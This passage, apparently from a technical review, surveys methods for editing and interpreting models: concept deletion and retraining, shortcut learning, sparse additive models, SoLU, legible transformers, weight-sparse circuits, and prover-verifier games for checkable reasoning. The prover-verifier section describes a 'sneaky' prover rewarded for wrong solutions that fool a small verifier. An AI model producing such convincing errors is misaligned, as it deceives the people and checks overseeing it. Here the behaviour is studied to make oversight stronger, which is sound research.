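| Concepts chosen by the participants | 71.9% |
| Concepts chosen using test results | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images like the test images | 82.4% |

All 30 participants improved average accuracy across the tasks, though only eight improved it on every task. Their choices achieved over 80% of the gain possible when choosing with access to the test results. The comparison with random deletions shows that the gain came from the participants' judgement, not from having fewer concepts.

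In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) edited a classifier, built on a small language model, that predicted from a short biography whether a person was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could not use the labels to separate gender from profession.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions, read the passages that activated each one most strongly, and deleted the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession. They call this method SHIFT. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's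 gender, where 50% is chance.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier did not start relying on gender again through substitute features. The algebra gives reason to expect that it would, because the retraining used the original data, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. The researchers had probably deleted so many gender-related features that the classifier could no longer easily recover gender from the rest.

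SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted signal in advance, but this test didn't show that it works without that knowledge. The researchers who judged the features had also built the dataset so that gender would mislead the classifier. They tried to apply the method to individual neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

In *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chose which concepts to delete. The method, CBM-HNMU, finds classes that an image network often confuses and trains a small concept-based model to imitate the network on those classes. It then uses labelled validation images to find the concepts that most often push predictions towards a wrong class or away from the right one. It deletes those concepts from the small model and trains the original network to match the edited model. Accuracy rose by about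 one percentage point on average, and by at most 2.64 points.

Random deletions helped in this study too. On flower photographs, one network's accuracy rose from 94.28% to 95.36% with the chosen deletions and to 94.72% with random ones. Random deletions also beat the unedited network in the other five comparisons, and in two of the six they produced more than half of the improvement that the chosen deletions did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra round of training. Thirty volunteers later rated the deleted concepts as plausible causes of confusion, but this doesn't show that they would have picked the same concepts themselves.

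### Substitutes after retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested deletion and retraining separately. One of its datasets was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A model that relies on the background does badly on the rarer combinations, so the main measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst.

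Six computer science graduate students chose which concepts to delete from two kinds of model: post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which describe concepts in words, and PIP-Net, which uses small image patches as concepts. The students knew from their instructions that models can exploit accidental patterns, such as the link between wolves and snow, and that the list of text concepts included some spurious ones. They did not know which concepts were spurious. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

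| Edit | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Deletion and CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone made the post-hoc models considerably worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that these models used only about 10 to 30 concepts and had depended so heavily on the background that they had learned little about the birds. PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts, and deletion harmed it less.

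Ordinary retraining replaced the deleted concepts with other background concepts. The original model's five main concepts for waterbirds included "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After deletion and retraining, the top five included "beach" and "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". A reviewer could delete these as well, but the model would still do better on the training data by finding another sign of the background.

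CBDebug, their own method, changes the data as well as the concept list. It first records how strongly each training image shows the deleted concepts. It then makes a copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, so that the deleted concepts no longer predict the label, and trains a classifier to tell the real records from the shuffled ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability *p* of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

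weight = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A waterbird on grass gets a high weight because it looks more typical of the shuffled data, while a waterbird at sea gets a low one. CBDebug also blends many of the low-weight images with pictures of deleted concepts, for example adding bamboo to a photo of a waterbird on water. The reweighting makes the model less likely to replace a deleted concept with a substitute such as "beach", which is useful only while backgrounds predict birds.

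The largest gain was 26.1 percentage points, for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds. Results there varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Reweighting without the blended images did slightly better, at 55.6%. When GPT-3.5, instead of the students, chose the deletions, deletion alone cut worst-group accuracy to 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3%.

### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

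Reliance can also move to something nobody has listed. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying models with two shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. Li and colleagues found that many methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other.

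They also found that many training images of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have a Chinese watermark across the middle, a shortcut that few reviewers would have thought of. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A version trained on restyled images to make it rely less on texture gained more on cartons, 52 points, but lost less accuracy overall, so these results don't show clearly whether it relied more on watermarks.

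*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that most evaluations check only whether a model avoids the known shortcuts. A model can pass these evaluations by using other shortcuts.

A fall in accuracy after an edit does not prove that the model has come to rely more on another shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from a score, and the prediction is correct when the total is above zero. As an invented example, suppose the car itself counts for 1, the background for 2 and the nearby object for 2.

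| Cues that mislead | Original total | Total without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Background and object | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Without the background, the model gets the first group wrong, although the weight on the object is still 2. The background had been cancelling the object's effect, which happened to make the predictions for this group correct. The worst group's total has improved, but not enough to make its predictions correct. Alavi proves that removing a shortcut from this kind of model never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms particular groups.

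Whether the remaining weights also rise depends on the model. They do in the regression example, but in one version of Alavi's model, where the cues are related only through the label, each cue keeps the same weight whatever else the model uses. To tell whether the model relies more on an object or has only lost the contribution of a deleted cue, a reviewer has to change the object in the image and measure how much the output changes, both before and after the model is edited.

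Alavi tested the idea on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Replacing the backgrounds at random during training removed the background shortcut, but accuracy on images with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and it reached 98.2% when Alavi removed both shortcuts. Removing only some of the shortcuts did more harm in an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts on pictures of cats and dogs. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by about 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

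In the same experiment, changing one shortcut at a time rarely changed the predicted label, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the underlying score found all eight. A reviewer who deletes a concept and sees no change in the labels should check the scores before concluding that the concept didn't matter.

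### Sparse additive models

Developers can also simplify a model by limiting it from the start. A *generalised additive model* computes a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

A reader can plot each curve and see how, for example, age changes a predicted risk. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes simplifying such a model by using fewer curves or smoother ones, though either change can hide something from the reader.

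*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of a model called an explainable boosting machine to study the number of curves. The dense version adjusts every feature's curve in turn, so weak features get some of the credit. The sparse version always adjusts the curve that reduces the error most, so a strong feature can absorb the signal of weaker features correlated with it.

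Chang and colleagues trained a dense model and a sparse model on records of defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. The two had almost the same overall error, but the dense model showed clear effects of race and sex while the sparse one showed almost none. Nobody had deleted race from the sparse model, but its training method had let other features stand in for it, so someone reading the model could conclude that race made no difference. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes, but they prefer the dense one for finding bias because it gives people something to investigate.

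Simplification also raised the error more for some groups than for others, compared with the dense model. The data came from the US census, and the task was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year.

| Change | Everyone | White | Native American | Other race | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse version | 5.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Dense, race deleted | 0.2% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
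| Dense, sex deleted | 2.3% | 2.3% | −1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.8% |

Deleting race barely changed the overall error, but it raised the error for Native Americans by 5.6%. This increase hardly shows in the average because only 311 of the more than 32,000 people were Native American. The Florida data showed a similar rise for Asian defendants, but that group had only 31 people, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

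Smoothing caused a different problem in a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. One feature measured how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood. Doctors often don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The dense model's curve therefore had a sharp dip at exactly 332 that marked these low-risk patients, though it looks like an error that a reviewer should smooth away. A model restricted to smooth curves couldn't represent the dip, and underestimated the risk for other patients with values between about 300 and 600.

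A better fix would be to add a separate feature that records whether anyone took the measurement, which would keep the signal and leave the curve smooth. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests something similar for age, with a smooth curve plus a separate step around retirement.

### Whether simple models have to be less accurate

Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records, short rule lists and simple scoring formulas often predict about as well as neural networks once someone has prepared the data carefully. Many people accept complex models because they assume that simpler ones are less accurate, but she calls this trade-off a myth. Her theoretical reason is that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. A readable model also makes mistakes in the data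 easier to find, and fixing them can improve accuracy.

Chang and colleagues' results partly support her. The sparse model, which uses fewer features, had an error only 0.5% higher than the dense model's on the Florida records, but 5.3% higher on the census data. Both models are additive and readable, so these differences reflect the effect of sparsity, not of interpretability as a whole.

Images are harder, because individual pixels have no meaning and developers must first choose a list of concepts. When Xiong and colleagues built a concept bottleneck on an unrestricted network, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.6% on flowers, from 62.4% to 54.5% on birds and from 64.6% to 56.3% on aircraft. A concept list that works well on one dataset may also not work well on another. A model using Yuksekgonul and colleagues' eight skin-lesion concepts nearly matched the original network on one collection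 of images, but on a second collection its AUC was 0.736, compared with 0.821 for the original network.

These losses don't refute Rudin's claim that a good simple model often exists for tabular data, and a better concept list may still exist. But her claim doesn't imply that a reviewer can reach a good simple model by deleting parts of a complex one. When Srivastava and colleagues cut trained models down to five concepts per class, many predictions changed, but the same cut hardly changed the predictions of a model trained to use five.

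If many simple models fit equally well, as her argument supposes, a developer can probably find one that is easy to read, but its explanations may depend on the training method as much as on the data. Chang and colleagues trained three additive models of similar accuracy on the Florida records. One suggested strong racial bias in the data and another suggested none, so accuracy alone can't show which explanation to believe.

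The answer also depends on where people will use the model. In another of Alavi's experiments with cats and dogs, an ordinary network was right on 99.2% of test images that resembled the training data, but on none in the worst group. The animals alone supported only about 73% accuracy, and the rest came from four artificial shortcuts. Removing all four raised worst-group accuracy to about 71%. Without the shortcuts, predictions are much less accurate on familiar images but much more accurate on images where the shortcuts fail.

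Enouen and Galhotra found a similar trade-off on celebrity photographs. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the edit.

### When to trust a reviewer's judgement

Reviewers tend to judge concepts by their meaning and delete those that aren't part of the thing being classified, such as "dog" for the class "table". The effect on accuracy depends on whether the deleted concept would still predict the label where people use the model. In the MetaShift experiments, deleting such concepts improved accuracy because the researchers had removed the misleading object from the test images.

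The same common sense would delete grass from the explanation for "rabbit" in the earlier example. If future photographs also show rabbits on grass, that deletion would mostly remove useful signal. Enouen and Galhotra accept that an expert may want to keep a spurious concept that is likely to remain predictive. A reviewer's judgement is therefore most valuable when the reviewer knows something about future cases that no one could learn from the training data, for example that a hospital is about to replace the scanner whose markings the model has learned to recognise.

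The reviewer also has to know what the concept measures. Enouen and Galhotra's participants agreed on 97.9% of their choices for Waterbirds when they could see the image patches behind each concept, but on only 51.4% when they chose from a list of phrases. The models also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Showing example images is still a sensible precaution, because concept scores often fail to match their names.

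Mistaken judgements can greatly reduce accuracy. Alavi simulated them in the bird experiment by pasting a bird of the other class into some training images and keeping the old label, as if the bird were as irrelevant as the background. When these made up 5% of the edited images and the watermark shortcut was still present, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The bird had become a less reliable guide to the label, so the model relied more on the watermark. Accuracy fell less when Alavi had removed both shortcuts, which suggests that reviewers need to be most careful when they can fix only part of the problem.

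Before deleting a concept, a reviewer can check for substitutes by training a simple model to predict the concept's score from the scores of the remaining concepts. If the prediction is poor, deletion will probably remove most of the signal. If it is good, refitting on the same data will bring much of the signal back, so the developer also needs to delete the substitutes, as Marks and colleagues did, or reweight the data. Comparing the results with those of random deletions shows whether the reviewer's choices helped, and measuring accuracy for each group shows which groups lose accuracy.

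The developer can also choose not to refit. In the two-feature example, this keeps the weight on *x*₁ at 1, so *x*₁ doesn't become a proxy for *x*₂, but the error is 4.00 instead of 2.56. Not refitting may be the better choice for a feature such as race, where the aim is to stop the model using it even if accuracy falls. It works only if the remaining weights are good enough on their own. They were not in Enouen and Galhotra's post-hoc model for Waterbirds, where deletion without retraining cut worst-group accuracy roughly in half.

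## Training internal units to look clean

Marks and colleagues found that individual *neurons*, the units that make up a network, are often hard to interpret. Many respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it spreads each feature across several neurons and uses each neuron for several features.

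Some researchers have tried to train networks so that more units each respond to one recognisable thing. Their experiments mostly use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward layers process the information at each position separately.

### Softmax Linear Units

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the formula that turns the inputs of feed-forward neurons into activations. The new formula, SoLU, is

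SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*),

where *x* lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns these inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. The neurons therefore compete:

| Inputs to four neurons | Approximate activations |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one that spans four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training toward putting each feature on its own neuron.

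Members of the team then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated each neuron, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%, a gap that could be due to chance with so few neurons.

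SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides the results by their standard deviation. If SoLU shrinks all the activations in a layer by the same factor, this step undoes the shrinkage. A feature spread across many neurons can then pass through at full strength when no single neuron is strongly active. The evaluators looked at activations before layer normalisation, but the rest of the network uses the normalised ones.

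To look for hidden features, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and unblinded, and it covered only one neuron. The recovery in performance also suggests that the model needed the suppressed features, although normalisation may have helped training in other ways.

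Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others, and that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly think they understood everything. They still considered SoLU an improvement. In a note added later, they were more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active. They thought the measure was especially unreliable when training favours clean strong activations, as it does with SoLU.

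### Penalising indecisive units

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) builds transformers from units that perform simple logical operations. Each feed-forward unit computes two scores between 0 and 1, *A* and *B*, and combines them as *A* × *B* ("A and B") or *A* × (1 − *B*) ("A and not B"). The values that attention layers move between positions can have the same form. The model learns what *A* and *B* detect as it trains to predict text.

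Oskin first tried to make attention readable by tying each unit's output to the vocabulary, so that the output would translate directly into words. The outputs were easy to read, but the units stopped responding to the text and produced a constant output that favoured common words. Oskin therefore restricts what a unit detects but not how it affects later layers.

A score near 0 or 1 is easier to read than one near 0.5, so training adds a *crispness* penalty, *v*(1 − *v*), for each score *v*. It is 0.25 when *v* is 0.5 and zero when *v* is 0 or 1. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, shows why this can go wrong. Write E for an average over inputs and μ for the average score. The variance is E[*v*²] − μ², so E[*v*²] = variance + μ², and

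E[*v*(1 − *v*)] = μ − E[*v*²] = μ(1 − μ) − variance.

| Unit | μ(1 − μ) | Variance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (1) for half of inputs, otherwise off (0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| On for 1% of inputs, otherwise off | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 for half of inputs, 0.7 for the rest | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The penalty is zero for the first three units, so it doesn't distinguish a working detector from a *dead constant*, a unit that gives the same score whatever the input. Becoming a dead constant is also the easier way to avoid the penalty, since the unit doesn't have to learn to detect anything. Dead units rarely recover because the sigmoid function that produces the score *v* has a slope of *v*(1 − *v*), which is almost zero when *v* is near 0 or 1, so training can barely adjust them.

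When Oskin applied the penalty to the feed-forward scores, only 2% of them remained both crisp and responsive to the input. The model also got worse at LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, was 240, compared with 153 when the feed-forward scores had no penalty. Dead units carry no signal, so the penalty had removed information the model needed.

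### The variance floor

Oskin's remedy is a second penalty, the *variance floor*:

floor penalty = average over scores of max(0, 1 − variance / 0.003).

A unit whose score never changes has a penalty of 1, and a unit whose score has a variance above 0.003 has none. A detector that outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.0099, so it has no penalty. If it outputs 1 on only 0.1% of inputs, its variance is about 0.001 and its penalty is 0.67. A unit that detects a particular surname could easily be active that rarely, so the variance floor may push it to respond to other things as well.

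Another change lets each unit mix its logical operation with a conventional activation in learned proportions, with a penalty on the conventional part. The table shows how the results changed. A score counts as legible if its variance is at least 0.003 and more than half of its values on new text are within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

| Training | Legible feed-forward scores | Legible attention scores | LAMBADA perplexity |
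|---|---|---|---|
| Crispness penalty | 2% | 20% | 240 |
| With variance floor | 25% | 45% | 144 |
| With floor and learned mixing | 78% | 50% | 143 |

The final model performed about as well as a conventional transformer of the same size, which is good evidence that the floor repairs the damage from the crispness penalty. The evidence that models can be made legible without losing performance is weaker, because the models had only 125 million parameters and Oskin trained each version once. Models in which more than about half of the feed-forward units were purely logical also became unstable late in training.

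The 78% figure is also unstable because the floor uses the same variance threshold as the definition of legibility, and training leaves many scores just above that threshold. Small changes in variance can therefore move the figure by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. The average share of values near 0 or 1 is steadier, at about 90%.

The count also leaves out the conventional part of each unit. On average, logical operations made up 81% of a unit, and only about a fifth of units were more than 90% logical. The conventional part uses the total that the sigmoid converts into *A*, so it can pass on differences in strength that a crisp score loses. In Parisini and colleagues' concept models, passing on such totals increased leakage. Removing the conventional part from the trained model and measuring the drop in accuracy would show how much the model relies on it.

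### What units detect and what people can name

A legible score shows that a unit responds decisively, but not what it responds to. Oskin checked whether the output of each feed-forward unit favoured a recognisable group of words. Only 38.7% of outputs did when translated directly into the vocabulary. The middle layers represent information in a different form from the final layer, and a learned correction for this raised the figure to 65.3%.

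The remaining 35% may still detect something useful. One pattern, which spanned 21 units in the deeper layers, responded to boundaries between clauses and sentences. A person can describe this pattern, but no group of words matches it. Oskin suggests that other units may detect things for which people have no concept. A reviewer who kept only units with names could therefore remove information that the model uses.

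Naming every unit would not explain the model either. Removing any one of the "A and B" units hardly changed the predictions, but removing all of them raised the prediction error by 0.65 nats per token (a word or part of a word). In the early layers, many units had the same function. In the deeper layers, abstract concepts were spread across many units, and no single unit could replace the group.

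The most active units could also be misleading. In each layer, one pattern accounted for 74–90% of the variation in these units' output. But when Oskin removed the units' output in one of the last layers and restored only this pattern, the model recovered 3.7% of the lost performance. The model relied mostly on weaker patterns that a reader would probably have ignored.

### Making units independent

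Oskin then added a penalty on the correlation between units. The average correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.016, and the number of later units that read a typical concept fell from about 21 to 1.4. Changing a concept now required editing one unit instead of a median of 562, and it had far fewer side effects.

Explanations of some predictions also became shorter. About 15 components accounted for the model's prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger", compared with 31 without the new penalty and about 1,200 in a conventional transformer. Other predictions still involved hundreds of components, and the share of legible feed-forward scores fell from 78% to 62%. Making concepts easier to edit can therefore make individual units harder to read, even within one model.

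Accuracy did not fall on the usual tests, but the penalty may have a drawback that they don't measure. A shared feature for royalty can help with sentences about both kings and queens, and it may also help a model handle new combinations of familiar ideas. The penalty discourages such sharing. Oskin tested the model only on text similar to its training data and says unfamiliar combinations should be tested next.

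### Testing whether features moved

Another approach limits the connections between units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall error.

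The researchers also tested whether the model relied on these circuits. When they fixed every unit outside a circuit at its average activation, the model could still do the task, and when they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. One circuit averaged a signal over the text to judge how deeply a list was nested, and they correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The strength of that signal mattered, as it does with soft concept scores, so describing the unit as "on" or "off" would have been incomplete. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

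*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 units got over 95% of cases right, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

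Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only examples where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by checking the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong.

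Layer normalisation was again part of the problem. Removing units makes the remaining activations smaller, and normalisation scales them back up, so a few units can appear to have the effect of many. When Drori prevented this rescaling, the circuits became much larger. Drori blames the search method and says the results aren't evidence against sparse training itself.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) limited the same rescaling in a study of image models that had some weights removed after training. The weights fell into more clearly separate groups, but the circuits contained no fewer units than before. Removing weights from a finished model therefore may not bring the benefits of training it to be sparse.

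In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

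| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures cover non-zero weights in the feed-forward layers. The large gap between sparse and dense models on new text is good evidence that sparse training changes the computation as well as how it looks. But at least 85% of the tested weights in the sparse models had no short rule that worked reliably. Many of the rules that seemed to work at first failed on new text, so a reviewer may learn little about the rest of the model's behaviour from a description that fits the examples they have seen.

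## Training models to reason in text that people can follow

Training can make a language model's reasoning trace harder to follow, even though the trace is in words and so looks easier to read than a network's internal units. Developers usually teach models to reason by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training does not reward clear reasoning. Developers can add legibility to the score, but this may lower accuracy if the model was using text that the new score discourages.

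### A small model as the checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of working through each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

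They then tried a *prover-verifier game*, adapted from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. A large model, the *prover*, writes a solution, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The verifier is a cheap substitute for a human checker. In the main experiment, its initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

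The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. Training rewards it for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be correct in the *helpful* role and wrong in the *sneaky* role. The sneaky solutions train the verifier on convincing mistakes.

Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier compares correct and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
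2. The prover then trains against this verifier, in a randomly chosen role for each problem.

Both models return to their original weights before the next round, but the verifier's training data now include solutions from the latest prover. A trick that worked on the verifier in one round therefore tends to fail in the next. The two models train on separate halves of the problems, so the verifier can't memorise the answers to the prover's problems.

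The prover's reward explains much of the change in its accuracy. The prover writes a group of solutions for each problem and role. *V*′ is a solution's verifier score minus the group's average.

| Role and solution | Reward if *V*′ is above 0 | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | *V*′ | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −*V*′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | *V*′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −*V*′ | −1 |

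The helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution with a below-average score, but only −0.2 for a wrong solution with a *V*′ of 0.2. This discourages any method that the small verifier can't follow, even if it leads to the right answer.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

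### Completeness and soundness

The paper calls a prover checkable if it meets two conditions:

- *Completeness* means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution.
- *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the completeness of a set of concepts.

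Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then makes the best possible response. They prove that the game's stable outcomes are exactly those that meet both conditions. Real networks can only approximate this game, so the experiments measure how accurate the helpful prover is and how much training a sneaky prover needs to fool the verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, and larger ones resisted better.

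Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this definition of completeness mixes checkability with correctness. A prover that is right 60% of the time falls well short of it, even if the verifier judges every solution correctly. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. Under their definition, a model can be fully checkable but often wrong, which is useful when measuring how much accuracy a model loses when it is made more legible.

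### What people could check, and the cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model also suited people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The contractors made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

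The game avoided this problem. By the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written working. The helpful prover also solved many more problems. No person had rated solutions during the training, so this is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, at least for short maths problems.

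The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot study with ten people, accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round. But the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The verifier's size also mattered. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive filler. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues say that better training settings might have helped in both cases. They also suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

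Kim and Lee report that the helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This 20-point gap is the *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to give answers that are easy to check. OpenAI says training with the game produced half the improvement that training on correctness alone did, which would mean the starting model was about 40% accurate.

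Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic. The prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text, so any restriction on the justification also restricted its reasoning. The prover's helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of weights, and interference from the sneaky role may have caused the helpful prover's accuracy to fall towards the end of each round.

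The problems were also easy by later standards. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that newer reasoning models reach 90% or more on grade-school maths in several languages. Models that do this well can hardly be losing 20 points of accuracy on such problems, but this doesn't show how much they would lose on harder ones.

Kim and Lee also found a loss of accuracy in a small experiment with older open models. Their starting model solved 9.6% of grade-school problems. Training for correctness raised this to 57.0%, but a version of the prover-verifier game produced only about a quarter of that gain, reaching 22.3%. They warn that their prover had no space for rough work before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. They didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. They propose leaving the solver unchanged and training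 a second model to rewrite its solutions.

Neither experiment measured faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether someone can verify a solution, regardless of how the model reached it. This may be enough for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Legibility is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a loan decision depended on race, since a well-argued case for the decision would not show whether it did.

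### Keeping the reasoning in one language

A more modest goal is to keep the trace in a language the reader knows. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by being rewarded for correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, a high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its traces were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

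For the next model, R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace.

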